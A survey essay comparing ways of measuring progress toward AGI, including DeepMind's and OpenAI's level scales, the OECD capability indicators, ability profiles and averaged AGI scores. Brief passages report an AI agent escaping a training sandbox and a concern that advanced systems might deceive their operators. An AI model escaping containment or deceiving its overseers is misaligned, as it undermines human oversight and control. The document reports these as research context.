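Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels into their own autonomy scale for AI agents, which runs from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that needs no oversight. They argue that the top level is not a desirable goal unless the system is aligned, tightly contained and limited in what it can do. A developer who used either scale as a road map would be aiming for the level its creators consider most dangerous.

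Morris and colleagues also connect risks to the performance levels. Below Expert AGI, they expect harm to come mostly from people, through accident or malice. Expert AGI would bring economic disruption as more industries found it worthwhile to replace workers, though it would also make fewer mistakes. They place many of the most extreme concerns at the top two levels, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. (Anthropic's AI Safety Levels also use numbers, but they tie dangerous capabilities to required precautions and do not grade general ability.)

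Levels can be matched to risks only roughly, because a level does not show which abilities a system developed first. The researchers give the example of a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. People can also lose control of a system before anyone has determined its level. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated.

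### OpenAI's five roles

OpenAI's leaders presented a different ladder to employees in early July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it that month. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the wording of the company's document:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
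5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

OpenAI's leaders told employees that the company's systems were at level 1 and close to level 2, Reasoners. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a fuller description of Reasoners as systems that do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate-level education and no tools. This comparison group is clearer than that of any other level.

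DeepMind's performance levels are cumulative, since anyone at the 90th percentile is also above the 50th. OpenAI's levels, however, are roles, and a system can partly fill a higher role without filling a lower one. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than leading scientists can, which surely counts as aiding invention. Yet it can't hold a conversation or carry out a plan, so it partly meets level 4 while failing levels 1 and 3. People and organisations don't always follow the order of the levels either. A courier works independently all day without solving doctorate-level problems, and a family restaurant is an organisation that may employ no scientists.

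The boundaries of the roles are also uncertain. Lassiter and Bent found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, and companies stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires the language model to direct its own process and choice of tools. A program that always follows the same fixed steps to file an expense claim might therefore count as an agent, and so reach level 3, under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

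The order may make sense as a research plan, because reasoning may help a system to act over many steps, and acting may help it to run experiments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the first part of this argument in September 2024, according to Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*. He said that reaching level 2 had taken a while, but that it would lead quickly to level 3. This argument supports using the levels to forecast what OpenAI would build next, but it is little help to outsiders trying to classify a system that another company built in a different order.

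Goldman's main complaint is that the five levels do not mention AGI. This omission mattered in practice because OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's technology from before that point. A reader could not tell from the levels whether OpenAI would reach AGI at level 4, at level 5 or later.

### How OpenAI has used the ladder

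From the start, OpenAI called the levels "a work in progress". Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) records that the company used this phrase in a post on 23 July 2024, which also said the levels would help it and others track AI. Altman explained them publicly that September at a T-Mobile event, where he presented the new model o1 as an emerging Reasoner. He also compared o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports that he expected similarly large improvements to follow.

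At OpenAI's developer conference that autumn, Altman went further and said that the company had clearly reached level 2 with o1. He supported this with his impression that o1 was very smart and could do impressive cognitive work, which may well have been true, but outsiders had no way to reproduce his judgement. He said the company used the levels because the word AGI had become overloaded. *OpenAI DevDay 2024* (2024), a summary of that conversation, lists level 3 as the company's next aim.

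By 2026, OpenAI was describing its direction in other terms. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* covers a note in which Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's priorities, including building an automated AI researcher and accelerating the economy. An automated researcher would qualify as an Innovator, but it is a specific product goal, not a stage that every AI system must pass through.

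In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They backed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal keeps the idea of steps but defines them by a number instead of by roles described in words. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be. They suggested that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which a perplexity score alone cannot show.

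### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the second of whom works at Google DeepMind, call the Levels of AGI a valuable starting point but object to a simple division between narrow and general. A program that plays one board game and a car that handles the whole business of driving both count as narrow, though the car has a much wider range of tasks. Their alternative has five degrees, above a null value for systems that can do nothing in any domain:

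- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that call on different cognitive abilities
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: every human cognitive task in every domain

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3. The scale separates the two specialised systems, which would share a column in the DeepMind table, but it puts two language models with very different abilities at the same level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel capture some of that difference by rating a system's autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its effect on its surroundings on separate scales.

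The DeepMind researchers could answer that their definition of generality already refers to a range of tasks, and that the two columns only simplify it. More columns would show finer differences but would not determine how many tasks are enough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has the same problem at G.4, where "the majority" of domains depends on how one divides human thought into domains, just as "most tasks" depends on the list of tasks.

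### Levels without a test

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, asks whether definitions of AGI are fit for public adjudication, meaning that competent and independent evaluators could use them to decide whether a given system qualifies. The method comes from design science, which treats a concept or procedure as something to build for a purpose and then assess. It gives each definition a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria and deliberately computes no total. The Levels of AGI received these marks:

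| Criterion | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators can turn the definition into an agreed test | Partial | It describes a future benchmark but does not supply one |
| Breadth is part of the definition | High | Generality is an explicit dimension |
| The role of autonomy is explicit | High | Autonomy has its own scale |
| The comparison group is precise | Partial | The percentiles need further specification |
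| The rule keeps its meaning over time | Partial | There is no fixed procedure for revising levels or benchmarks |

A separate governance review by Aguilera Briones notes that DeepMind wrote the scheme and remains linked to the choice of benchmarks, certification and future revisions. Aguilera Briones does not treat this as evidence of bias in the ratings, but the arrangement would let a company with an interest in the result influence the test.

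The marks are one person's judgement, and no second rater has checked them. The high mark for breadth seems generous. The criterion requires either a set of domains fixed in advance or transfer to conditions that the system was not prepared for. DeepMind fixes no such set, so the mark must rest on DeepMind's emphasis on learning new skills, which it does not clearly make compulsory. The paper's criticism of the missing test is better supported, since Morris and colleagues acknowledge the gap.

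How much this matters depends on the purpose. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language as well as a way to measure progress, and Aguilera Briones accepts that some vagueness is tolerable in a shared vocabulary but not in a public verdict. Researchers can use "Emerging" and "Expert" to clarify a disagreement, even if they can't settle it. A regulator deciding whether a particular model was Expert AGI would first need the missing proportion and task list. None of the definitions Aguilera Briones examined received the top mark on all five criteria, and OpenAI's founding definition of AGI received a partial mark on each. Aguilera Briones did not examine OpenAI's five levels, but they would probably do worse than DeepMind's at specifying a comparison group, because only the Reasoners level has a clear one.

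### Where superintelligence begins

The upper levels of OpenAI's scale may describe superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, although readers expect the scale to measure progress towards human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several forms of superintelligence, including a mind like a person's that runs much faster and a system that achieves superior performance by combining many smaller intelligences. An AI system that does the work of a whole organisation looks like the combined form. Even a Reasoner might fit the fast form if it solved doctorate-level problems in seconds and in every subject at once.

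OpenAI's wording also allows a more modest reading. A laboratory assistant aids in invention, and a village bakery is an organisation. Level 5 could therefore include a system that can run the bakery, which would be useful without being superhuman, as well as one that can run a multinational drug company on its own, which no individual could do. The objection is decisive only if OpenAI meant the larger kind of organisation, and the five short descriptions do not specify the size.

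DeepMind's top level has a clearer boundary, since a general system becomes a superintelligence when it outperforms every human on a wide range of tasks. But this definition compares the system with individuals, whereas OpenAI's top level compares it with groups. Ten thousand copies of an Expert system might together do the work of a large company, even if each copy performed below the best human specialists. Such a system would be at OpenAI's top level but two levels below DeepMind's.

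## Giving each ability its own level

"Levels of AGI" suggested that developers publish the mix of levels a model reaches on different tasks. An ability profile makes this mix the main result. It rates each ability on its own scale of ordered levels, so a system can be at level 3 in language and level 2 in problem solving without anyone having to choose one level for the whole system. The levels can come from expert judgement, from comparison with a sample of people, or from the difficulty of the questions a system can answer.

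### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine human abilities, each with five levels. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes a system that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings, which its experts fixed in November 2024:

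| Ability | Level | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Models such as GPT-4o only just qualified, because they made up facts and reasoned poorly |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models had a strong social memory but limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Specialised planning programs excelled in narrow domains, while language models were too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | The game-playing program AlphaZero found surprising strategies |
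| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Models adjusted their approach but struggled to evaluate their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Models generalised from stored knowledge but did not learn from experience in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Systems coped with modest changes in lighting and appearance, but not large ones |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms worked well only in highly controlled settings |
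| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Robots could not reliably do tasks with many steps or work with people |

These ratings describe the state of the art in each ability, and no single system had all of them. The level 3 rating for creativity was based on AlphaZero, which cannot hold a conversation, while the experts rated typical language models at level 2 for creativity.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how the ratings were made. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts wrote the level descriptions. They then used formal tests, competitions and analyses of individual systems to find the highest level at which AI performed robustly. Where no good test existed, they used their own judgement. Another 25 researchers reviewed the results in late 2024. The ratings for language and vision therefore draw on decades of benchmarks,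 while those for creativity and social interaction depend much more on opinion.

The OECD gives two versions of the rule for reaching a level. One requires a system to have "most aspects" of the level's description, and the other requires all of them. The language rating of level 3 follows the looser version, since GPT-4o lacked some of what that level describes.

Levels also cannot be compared directly across scales, so a 3 in both language and vision does not mean that AI is equally close to people in both. All nine ratings are 2 or 3. The OECD calls this an indirect consequence of how it built the scales, because the experts put steps that AI had already achieved at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels. The experts also placed the same problem at different levels on different scales. Critical evaluation of knowledge, which would curb made-up facts, appears at level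 3 of the metacognition scale, but critical thinking appears only at level 5 of the language scale.

Expert ratings age quickly, and these were already old when the OECD published them, since they covered GPT-4o and an early preview of o1 but not the stronger reasoning models that came out in the following months. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, followed by a monthly survey of experts. In mid-2026, the page for its project *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* listed new publications but no new ratings. By November, models had improved greatly on benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. The OECD argues that human abilities change little over time, so the scales stay useful while AI moves up them. This is a good argument for keeping the scales, but readers who want to know what AI can do now also need new ratings.

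### From ratings to occupations

In May 2026 the OECD used the indicators to estimate which jobs AI is closest to being able to do. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares the levels an occupation requires with the levels AI has reached. A low value on the resulting AI Capability Gap index means that AI is close to meeting the job's requirements, so the job is more exposed.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives the example of adapting lessons to students' varying needs. The OECD tentatively judged that this task requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in the other two, so it falls short by two, three and two levels respectively.

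The full measure covers roughly 900 occupations. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports these gaps for some of the main groups:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
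| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks and data entry keyers were at or near zero. The OECD does not predict these jobs will disappear. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the effect on employment will also depend on costs, regulation and social choices.

The order of the groups is plausible, but the distances between them are hard to interpret. Subtracting one level from another treats the steps as equal, but the OECD's levels are ordinal. Closing a one-level gap in manipulation might take longer than closing a two-level gap in language.

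If the measure relies on the published levels, its "current" AI dates from November 2024. According to Wealth Professional, if AI advanced one level in the cognitive abilities, exposure would extend to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management. AI has probably advanced that far in at least some abilities since November 2024, and if so, the measure understates those occupations' exposure.

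### Placing a system among people

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a different kind of profile, based on measured comparisons with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition draw on several of the others. The researchers hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

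They propose a protocol with three stages:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers have not seen them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
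3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of these people whom the system outperforms, and report the uncertainty.

A system might then be at the 97th percentile in memory and the 30th in learning. A given percentile is usually much easier to reach here than in "Levels of AGI", which compares systems with skilled adults.

The framework also avoids the question of how many tasks count as "most". Burnell and colleagues single out systems that exceed the human median in all ten faculties, and systems that reach the 99th percentile in all ten. They chose the 99th percentile over the best score in the sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. But researchers still have to choose which tasks to use for each faculty.

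The paper proposes a protocol but does not score any real system, and its three example profiles are hypothetical. Many of the necessary tests did not yet exist, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the existing good tests were public and therefore open to contamination.

To fill the gaps, DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a blog post with almost the same title as the paper. DeepMind offered $200,000 for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to submit tests, and the organisers promised results on 1 June.

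There is little public documentation of what the contest produced. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry, a benchmark called Optimizer in the executive functions track. Entrants could try their tests on leading models through Kaggle, but placing a model on the human distribution would still require giving the tests to a representative sample of adults.

### Inferring levels from the questions

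In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) infer a system's levels from existing benchmarks. They first rate how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more, using a rubric that describes each level and gives three example questions for it. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might demand level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

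Of these 18 demand scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, cover features that make a question harder or easier for other reasons. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, although they require no greater skill at arithmetic. Atypicality reflects how unlikely a question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, to account for contamination.

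The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings matched it closely, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. One could object that a language model is helping to judge how hard the questions are for language models. *Using profiles of cognitive capability*, a later study using the same method, replies that the annotating model only applies rubrics that encode human expert judgement.

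To find a system's level on one ability, the researchers take the questions for which that ability is the greatest demand and fit a logistic curve to the results. The level is the demand at which the system has a 50% chance of success. In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success is

p = σ(a − d)

where a is the system's ability, d is the question's demand and σ is the logistic function.

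Suppose a system answers 100 spatial questions at each level and gets 88% right at level 1, 73% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 27% at level 4 and 12% at level 5. Its spatial ability is 3, and its overall score is 50%. If the benchmark's makers add 400 questions at level 5, the system's overall score falls to about 33%, but its ability is still 3 because its success rate at each level has not changed.

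Suppose the same system is at level 2 in logical reasoning and level 4 in knowledge of biology, and a new question requires level 4 in logic, level 1 in biology and no spatial reasoning. The system knows more than enough biology but is two levels short in logic. On the same curve, its chance of meeting the logical demand is about 12%. The profile therefore predicts a failure and identifies the likely cause, which an average score cannot do.

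Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models in this way. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that work through a problem step by step were stronger in reasoning and, more surprisingly, in social understanding. The demand ratings also predicted which individual questions a model would get right, and they outperformed other methods most on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since used the same ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model responds.

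Another advantage is that a model's levels stay the same whichever other models it is compared with. The levels still depend on the choice of benchmarks. Most of the 20 benchmarks made no demands on spatial reasoning or social understanding, so the evidence for a model's level in those abilities comes from a small part of the collection.

### Calibrating the levels to the world population

Level 4 in one ability may be much rarer among people than level 4 in another. The original demand scales used a base of 10 for every ability as a rule of thumb, so each step up made success ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues tested this assumption with results from two international school assessments (PISA and TIMSS), a set of open reasoning tests called ICAR, the UK Biobank health study and a benchmark with human results. They gave a language model a description of the people who had taken each test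 and their success rate on each question, and the model extrapolated these results to the whole world.

The steps differed greatly in size. The calibrated base was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition and 5.1 for knowledge. Three steps up the attention scale would therefore make success about 4,900 times rarer, while three steps up the knowledge scale would make it only about 130 times rarer. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, so people found high-level questions hardly more difficult than low-level ones. On the calibrated scales, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

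The estimates for the world population are the weak point. Romero and colleagues checked their method by having language models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83 with the true results, so the language models seem to have made the ordering of the TIMSS questions less accurate.

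Extrapolating to all of humanity is harder than either check, because many people have never taken a test like these. The researchers also warn that language models have Western and English-speaking biases, and that the errors grew with cultural distance. On the social scale, questions at higher levels came out as easier, probably because there were too few of them. The finding that the steps are unequal is therefore more secure than the estimate of any particular base.

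### Matching profiles to work

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, published in August 2026, combines demand scales with a survey of employees. Its researchers wrote rubrics for 18 abilities they considered relevant to work and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, use them to rate about 19,500 benchmark questions. The models' ratings did not reliably agree for attention or prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped those two abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight because many questions demanded several of them at once.

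They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. These are the averages:

| Ability | Accuracy on questions that require it | Inferred level (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (factual knowledge) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 |
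| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

All six systems had similarly shaped profiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall level, and its clearest lead was in planning, where it reached 4.25 and the next-highest system reached 2.37.

The inferred levels differ far more than the accuracies. Systems did almost equally well on questions requiring factual knowledge and those requiring planning, partly because nearly all the questions required both. To separate the two, the researchers used a statistical model in which a system's weakest ability on a question has the most influence on whether it succeeds. They tested the model on 20 simulated systems with known profiles and recovered those profiles with an average correlation of 0.84. But the simulated systems followed the model's assumption about the weakest ability, so the test does not show that real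 tasks work this way, as the researchers acknowledge.

The other half of the comparison came from a survey of employees in six areas of work, from warehouses to client care, with 410 of 539 responses kept after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, then divided 100 points among the five abilities most essential to each activity. Problem solving and decision making were at or near the top of the activities in every area. Across nearly all activities, employees gave the most weight to planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to carry out a procedure). AI systems therefore seem well suited to part of what most jobs require, but planning, which employees considered important, is one of the systems' weaker abilities.

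The suitability score S of a system for an activity is a weighted geometric mean of its abilities, which on the logarithmic scale is an ordinary weighted average:

ln S = Σ w · c

Here c is the system's level on an ability and w is the weight that employees gave it. A system with the average levels in the table would score (5.59 + 1.99) / 2 = 3.79 on an activity that depended equally on factual knowledge and planning. A system at 3.79 in both would get the same score but would be the safer choice for work that one bad plan would ruin. The researchers therefore treat the scores as a guide to which uses are worth a trial, not as probabilities of success.

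This design deals with part of the ageing problem in the OECD's ratings. Employees describe their own work, which they know well and which changes slowly, while the AI system's levels come from its results on the benchmark questions. When a new model comes out, evaluators can rerun the questions without repeating the survey. The study's results already need this update, because none of its six systems is among the strongest models of late 2026. No question in the collection reached level 5 on any of the merged abilities, so stronger models may also need harder questions.

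### Whether human categories fit machines

All of these profiles take most of their categories from the study of human minds, but the abilities of AI systems may not divide up the same way. Burnell and colleagues think that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems probably have cognitive processes that people lack. A profile made only of human abilities would leave those processes out.

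The researchers also disagree about which categories of human ability to keep. Zhou and colleagues omitted working memory because they did not consider it very informative about AI, while the workplace study included it. The OECD gives creativity its own scale, but Burnell and colleagues left it out because it is difficult to measure objectively. The OECD also drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but omitted it from the release.

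One reply is that the right categories depend on the purpose. Employers describe jobs in terms of human abilities, so a comparison between AI and a job has to use similar terms, regardless of how the AI system works internally. Burnell and colleagues also present their list as a practical starting point.

Zhou and colleagues defend their categories by a more demanding standard, that good categories should predict success on new tasks. Theirs did so better than the alternatives they tried. This is the best evidence that the approach works, but it only partly supports the human categories. The researchers say much of the predictability comes from volume, atypicality and how easy the answer is to guess, none of which is a mental ability.

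### Communicating a profile

Nine or eighteen levels are harder to remember and report than one. Profiles also make systems harder to rank. If one model is better at language and another at planning, their profiles do not determine which is more capable overall.

The OECD responds by describing each level in plain words, so that a policymaker can learn, without interpreting test results, that robots cannot reliably do tasks with many steps. Many readers also need only part of a profile. An education ministry considering an AI tutor, for example, has little use for the manipulation rating. As for ranking, a defender of profiles can reply that there may be no fact about which of two such models is more capable overall, and that a single level would only hide this.

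People who use profiles still tend to reduce them to one number when making a decision. The OECD's gap index does this for an occupation, and the suitability score does it for a work activity. Both weight each ability according to the requirements of the work. A score for general intelligence isn't tied to a particular job, so its designers have to choose the weights themselves. For example, one AGI score based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities uses equal weights.

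## Averaging cognitive abilities into one AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025), 33 researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety define AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test ten equally weighted abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Full marks require mastery of everything tested, which is more than most people with a degree could show. The score leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and the researchers do not offer it as a prediction of which jobs AI will automate.

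### A theory drawn from human test scores

The ten abilities are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the classification behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it by giving many tests to large groups of people and studying which results go together. People with large vocabularies usually have good general knowledge, for example, but vocabulary predicts reaction time much less well. Psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain such correlations.

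Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills gained through learning. John Horn extended the list of abilities. In a 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies, John Carroll arranged abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning. Carroll grouped related narrow abilities, which correlate, into broad abilities, such as visual processing. The broad abilities also correlate, which is the evidence for a single general ability at the top. CHC theory combines Carroll's layers with Cattell and Horn's work.

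Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains and tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describing the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
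| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Counting the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
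| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, while GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage. A third of the 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do in these tests. The first version of the paper reported 58% for GPT-5 because its summary listed 5 points for working memory, but the component scores for that domain add up to 4.

### Turning tests for people into tests for machines

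The paper breaks each domain into narrower abilities, with sample tasks and, in some cases, pass marks. In science, a model earns one point for getting the top grade on one of three Advanced Placement exams for American high-school students (physics, chemistry or biology), and the maximum of two points for getting it on two. A grade of at least 4 out of 6 on essays from a graduate admissions test earns all three points for writing. To test long-term memory storage, the tester might show the model a draft of a novel and ask the next day how it ended.

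Pass marks make the score rise unevenly as a model improves. Common sense is worth two points with no partial credit, and one of its requirements is more than 85% accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations. A model that improved from 50% to 84% on PIQA would gain no points, while a further rise to 86% could earn it both.

Passing a named test doesn't prove that a model has the ability being tested, because the model may have memorised the answers. The researchers therefore recommend rephrasing questions or using similar ones, and they allow evaluators to substitute better tests as they appear. This makes the score harder to inflate by training on a particular benchmark. It also leaves room for judgement, and the researchers accept that different people may score the same system differently.

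No score for a 2026 model seems to be available. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A month later, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used the GPT-5 results to represent a frontier model. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, but noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions. The 57% is therefore a historical result and a poor indication of how close AI is to the definition now.

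In 2025, GPT-5 was not the best model in every domain. It scored zero out of four for avoiding made-up facts, but Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that Anthropic's Claude models made up far fewer and were approaching human rates. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough.

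### What the arithmetic mean assumes

The total is an arithmetic mean. If s_i is the share of the available points that a system earns in domain i, and there are n domains, then

A = (1/n) · Σ s_i

This formula counts a point the same wherever the system earns it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, objects that equal increases in two scores are not necessarily equal improvements, even when both scores are put on a scale from zero to one. The AGI score oddly gives planning one point, for example, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately.

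The formula also assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, an assumption Reynolds and others call compensability. A system at 60% in all ten domains has the same 60% total as a system at 100% in six domains and 0% in four. If the second system lacks vision, hearing, speed and long-term memory storage, it might write excellent legal briefs, but it couldn't work as a receptionist, who has to answer the phone and recognise returning visitors. The first system might do that job poorly, but it has some of every ability the job needs.

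Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they warn that a system scoring 90% overall but with no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They provide the total "for convenience" and recommend publishing the ten domain scores with it. DeepMind's later framework also has ten categories but reports each one separately.

As the total rises, fewer domains can have very low scores. At 57%, a system could score zero in as many as four domains. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would have lost fewer than five points in total, and since each domain is worth ten, it would have to score above 50% in every one. At 100%, every kind of average gives the same result.

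### A stricter average

Also in October 2025, Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed replacing the arithmetic mean with a family of averages called generalized means:

M_p = ((1/n) · Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

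If all the scores are equal, every one of these averages gives the same result. They differ when a system is uneven. The following table shows the averages for a system with nine domains at 100% and one weaker domain:

| Score in the weak domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

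If a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, the arithmetic mean is 90% and the geometric mean is 0%, because any product that includes a zero is zero. With 50% in the tenth domain, the geometric mean is still about 93%, but it drops from about 63% to 0% when the score in that domain falls from 1% to 0%.

Fourati doesn't choose a single exponent. The coherence-based score is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1:

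C = ½ · ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Using the domain scores from the first version of the AGI paper, Fourati calculates scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, compared with arithmetic means of 58% and 27%.

The 24% score depends heavily on one domain. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, three points higher than GPT-5's, but the formula gives it a coherence-based score of about 55%. A measure that more than doubles after a modest gain in one domain is a poor guide to overall improvement, though one could defend the jump on the grounds that a little memory is far more useful than none.

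The scores also depend on how zeros are treated. Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one in a million to keep the calculation from breaking down. With that floor, the geometric mean for nine perfect domains and one at zero is about 25% instead of 0%, and GPT-5's is 16%. A floor of 1% would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39% and its coherence-based score to about 36%. The AGI tests are far too coarse to distinguish an ability of 1% from zero, so they give no reason to prefer either floor.

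In support of the stricter score, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to GPT-5's strict score of 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on another difficult reasoning test, close to its strict score of 7%. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, and an easier reasoning test would have matched the arithmetic mean.

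### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

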